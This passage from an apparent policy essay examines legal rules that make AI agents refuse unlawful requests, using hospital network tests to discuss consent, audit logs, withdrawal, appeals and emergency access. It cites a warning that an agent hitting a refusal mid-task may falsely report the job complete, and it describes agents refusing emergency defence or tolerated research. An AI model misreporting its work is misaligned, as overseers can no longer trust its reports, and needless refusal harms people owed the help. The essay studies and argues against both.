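Records create a more serious risk, because the log of a network test lists the hospital's weaknesses and would be extremely useful to a thief. The deployer should therefore keep the consent form and the result of the check, while the hospital keeps the detailed log. The deployer can also store a digital fingerprint of the log, so that neither the hospital nor the firm can alter it later without being noticed. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a similar system, in which each entry in the audit trail depends cryptographically on the one before, so that a missing entry is noticeable. It also treats permission as a signed document, modelled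 on the contract of mandate in Italian civil law, and enforces it at a point that the agent can't bypass. Lawyers already know how such contracts handle scope, delegation and revocation, which should make disputes easier to settle.

### Withdrawal, appeal and foreign credentials

A hospital must be able to call off a test immediately, for example when ambulances start arriving from a motorway accident. But stopping halfway can be dangerous, because the agent may have created a test account that an attacker could use, or restarted a server that is not yet back online. The consent form should therefore describe a safe way to stop. After consent is withdrawn, the agent would start no new attacks, undo only the changes that the form lists, and report the rest. Withdrawal shouldn't remove responsibility for what has already happened. In the registry that Blycha and colleagues propose, revocation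 takes effect on the agent, while the responsible person remains legally accountable.

Appeals matter most to people whose living depends on access. Anthropic currently lets people it rejects from its cybersecurity programme reapply after seven days, and an organisation seeking a higher tier can use a lower one in the meantime if it qualifies. These practices are useful, but the same company makes the new decision, and an independent reviewer would be fairer. Companies will object that explaining a rejection teaches criminals how to pass, so the deployer could give the applicant a general reason, such as "we could not confirm your accreditation", and show the details only to the reviewer. A small fee, refunded to those who win, would discourage hopeless appeals.

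Whether to believe a foreign credential is a separate question from whether it gives its holder any rights in the provider's country. If the Ghanaian doctor's licensing board signs her credential, an American provider could accept that she is a doctor, but she still would not be allowed to prescribe oxycodone in Ohio. The EU already requires every member state to recognise the most trusted class of electronic signature from any other, which settles the first question within Europe but not the second.

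A network test can involve three countries, as when a tester in Germany examines an Ohio hospital whose records sit on a server in Ireland. The cautious rule requires the test to be lawful in all three. That will block some harmless work, but the alternative is to let the tester pick the country with the most permissive law. A government might also sign false credentials for its own spies. If a regulator approved individual issuers rather than whole countries, it could suspend a licensing board that issues false credentials without rejecting every honest professional from the same country.

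### When the proof is missing

Refusing by default can be unsafe when the system that supplies the required proof has failed. Suppose criminals encrypt a hospital's computers at three in the morning, including the one that signs consent forms. The hospital's security firm asks its agent to enter the infected servers and isolate them. The agent can't verify the hospital's consent, so it refuses, and the hospital loses more data with each minute of delay.

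The hospital can prepare for this by signing an emergency consent in advance and leaving it with the firm. The consent would cover only reversible defensive steps, such as disconnecting a server, and would expire 24 hours after first use. US health-privacy rules already require hospitals to have a procedure for reaching patient records in an emergency, so they are familiar with this kind of planning. Someone could steal the consent, but they could only take those reversible steps, and the log would show it.

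The duty to announce a refusal also matters. Campbell and colleagues warn that if an autonomous agent meets a refusal partway through a job, it may report the work as complete and leave the system exposed. A person who knows about the refusal can at least do the job by hand.

### The problem of perfect enforcement

All the clauses so far are meant to make the rule more reliable, and some critics think that reliability is the danger. People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support. Lawfare's workshop proceedings cite a speed camera in Zurich that the authorities scrapped after it issued millions in fines. They also cite European data-protection rules that regulators enforce selectively. Automatic monitoring could make those rules stricter in practice than legislators intended. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a legal system probably needs some disobedience to change.

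Network testing is a good example. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. A researcher who finds a flaw in a hospital's website without asking first may have broken that law, but federal prosecutors should not charge her, and the hospital may be grateful. The table would still require an agent to refuse to help her, so anyone who works through an agent would lose the leeway that prosecutors give to people.

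Part of the answer is that refusal is much milder than punishment. The researcher pays no fine and can still do the work herself. The statute should keep refusal mild by not requiring agents to report refused requests to the police. This answer becomes weaker as people depend more on agents, and being able to do the work by hand may not help a researcher much when she is competing with AI-assisted criminals.

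A legislature can also write tolerated conduct into the schedule. It could let an identified researcher use an agent for passive checks that read no private data and disrupt nothing, if she reports her findings to the owner. This replaces a prosecutor's discretion with a written exception, which is more predictable but will miss cases that nobody foresaw, so the schedule should list only serious acts. People lose little leeway they value when an agent refuses to break into a hospital without permission, but an agent that refused to help with any parking violation or unlicensed lemonade stand would be intolerable.

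Uniformity is a harder problem. Human officials interpret a vague law in many different ways, and courts learn from the results. If millions of agents apply one interpretation, a mistake in it affects everyone on the same day. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent, and suggest sending disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. The proceedings raise the related question of whether an agent should follow a statute's literal words or its purpose. The legislature should make that choice, not the developer. Each row of the schedule could expire, perhaps three years after it takes effect, so that legislators would have to look at which lawful requests the agents had refused before they could renew it.
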